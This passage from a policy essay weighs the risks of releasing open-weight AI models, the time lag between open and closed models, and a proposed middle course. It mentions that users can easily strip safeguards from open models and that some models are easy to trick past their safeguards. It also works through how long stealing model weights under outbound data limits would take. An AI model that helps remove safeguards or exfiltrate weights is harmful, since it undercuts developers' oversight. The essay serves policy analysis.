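A limit on release in one country may also miss its main target. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Xataka argues that restrictions would mainly hold back American and European open developers, since Qwen and DeepSeek weights are already on millions of servers and hard drives. This argument is persuasive for models that people have already downloaded, but less so for future ones, because governments could still agree to limit their release.

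### The case against

The case against open release is that the developer loses control of the model. Hedlin points out that users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily. The developer cannot see what they ask, ban them or correct a dangerous fault in their copies, so none of the quotas and checks that protect hosted models apply. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still help after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

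The harm a new release can do depends on what people can already download. Publishing a model adds little risk if an existing open model is stronger in every dangerous respect, but the first open model that can help an amateur make a weapon could add a great deal. A ban on all open models would therefore give up many of their benefits for little extra safety, though it would be reckless to promise never to restrict any.

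The Manhattan Institute proposes a middle course in which American developers would get an exemption from competition law so they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, provided each one first passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and harmless to the developers' own businesses.

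It also cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards. Those results give businesses a good reason to prefer American models, because outsiders may try to hijack their software. They are a weaker argument about deliberate misuse, since a criminal could also remove the safeguards from a downloaded American model.

### What a four-month lead is worth

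Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months, while Xataka gives a range of three to six months. For cyber abilities, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in July, according to Hedlin. A limit that applies only to closed models therefore delays access to similar abilities by roughly that long, until people can download a substitute. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the Institute's estimate holds for that model, an open model with comparable hacking ability would appear between August and November.

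The lag also indicates how strict a limit on outbound data needs to be. Once an equally good model is free to download, a thief gains little by stealing the old one. In the example with 100 million users and highly compressed answers, a thief who used all 2.5 GB a day would need 200 days to copy 500 GB, by which time open models would probably have caught up. But if the thief needed only 100 GB, as RAND advises companies to assume for a 1 TB model, copying would take 40 days, leaving the thief almost three months of advantage.

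These estimates are averages, and the gap may be much longer for a rare ability that only one developer has worked on. A thief could also steal a model while the company is still using it internally, months before its release. The gap could also widen if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, or if chip controls and defences against distillation became more effective.

A four-month delay helps against cyberattacks if defenders get the closed model first, because they can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. It helps much less in biology, where developing a vaccine or better preparing hospitals usually takes years. Even the new American rules on DNA screening need most of a year to take full effect.
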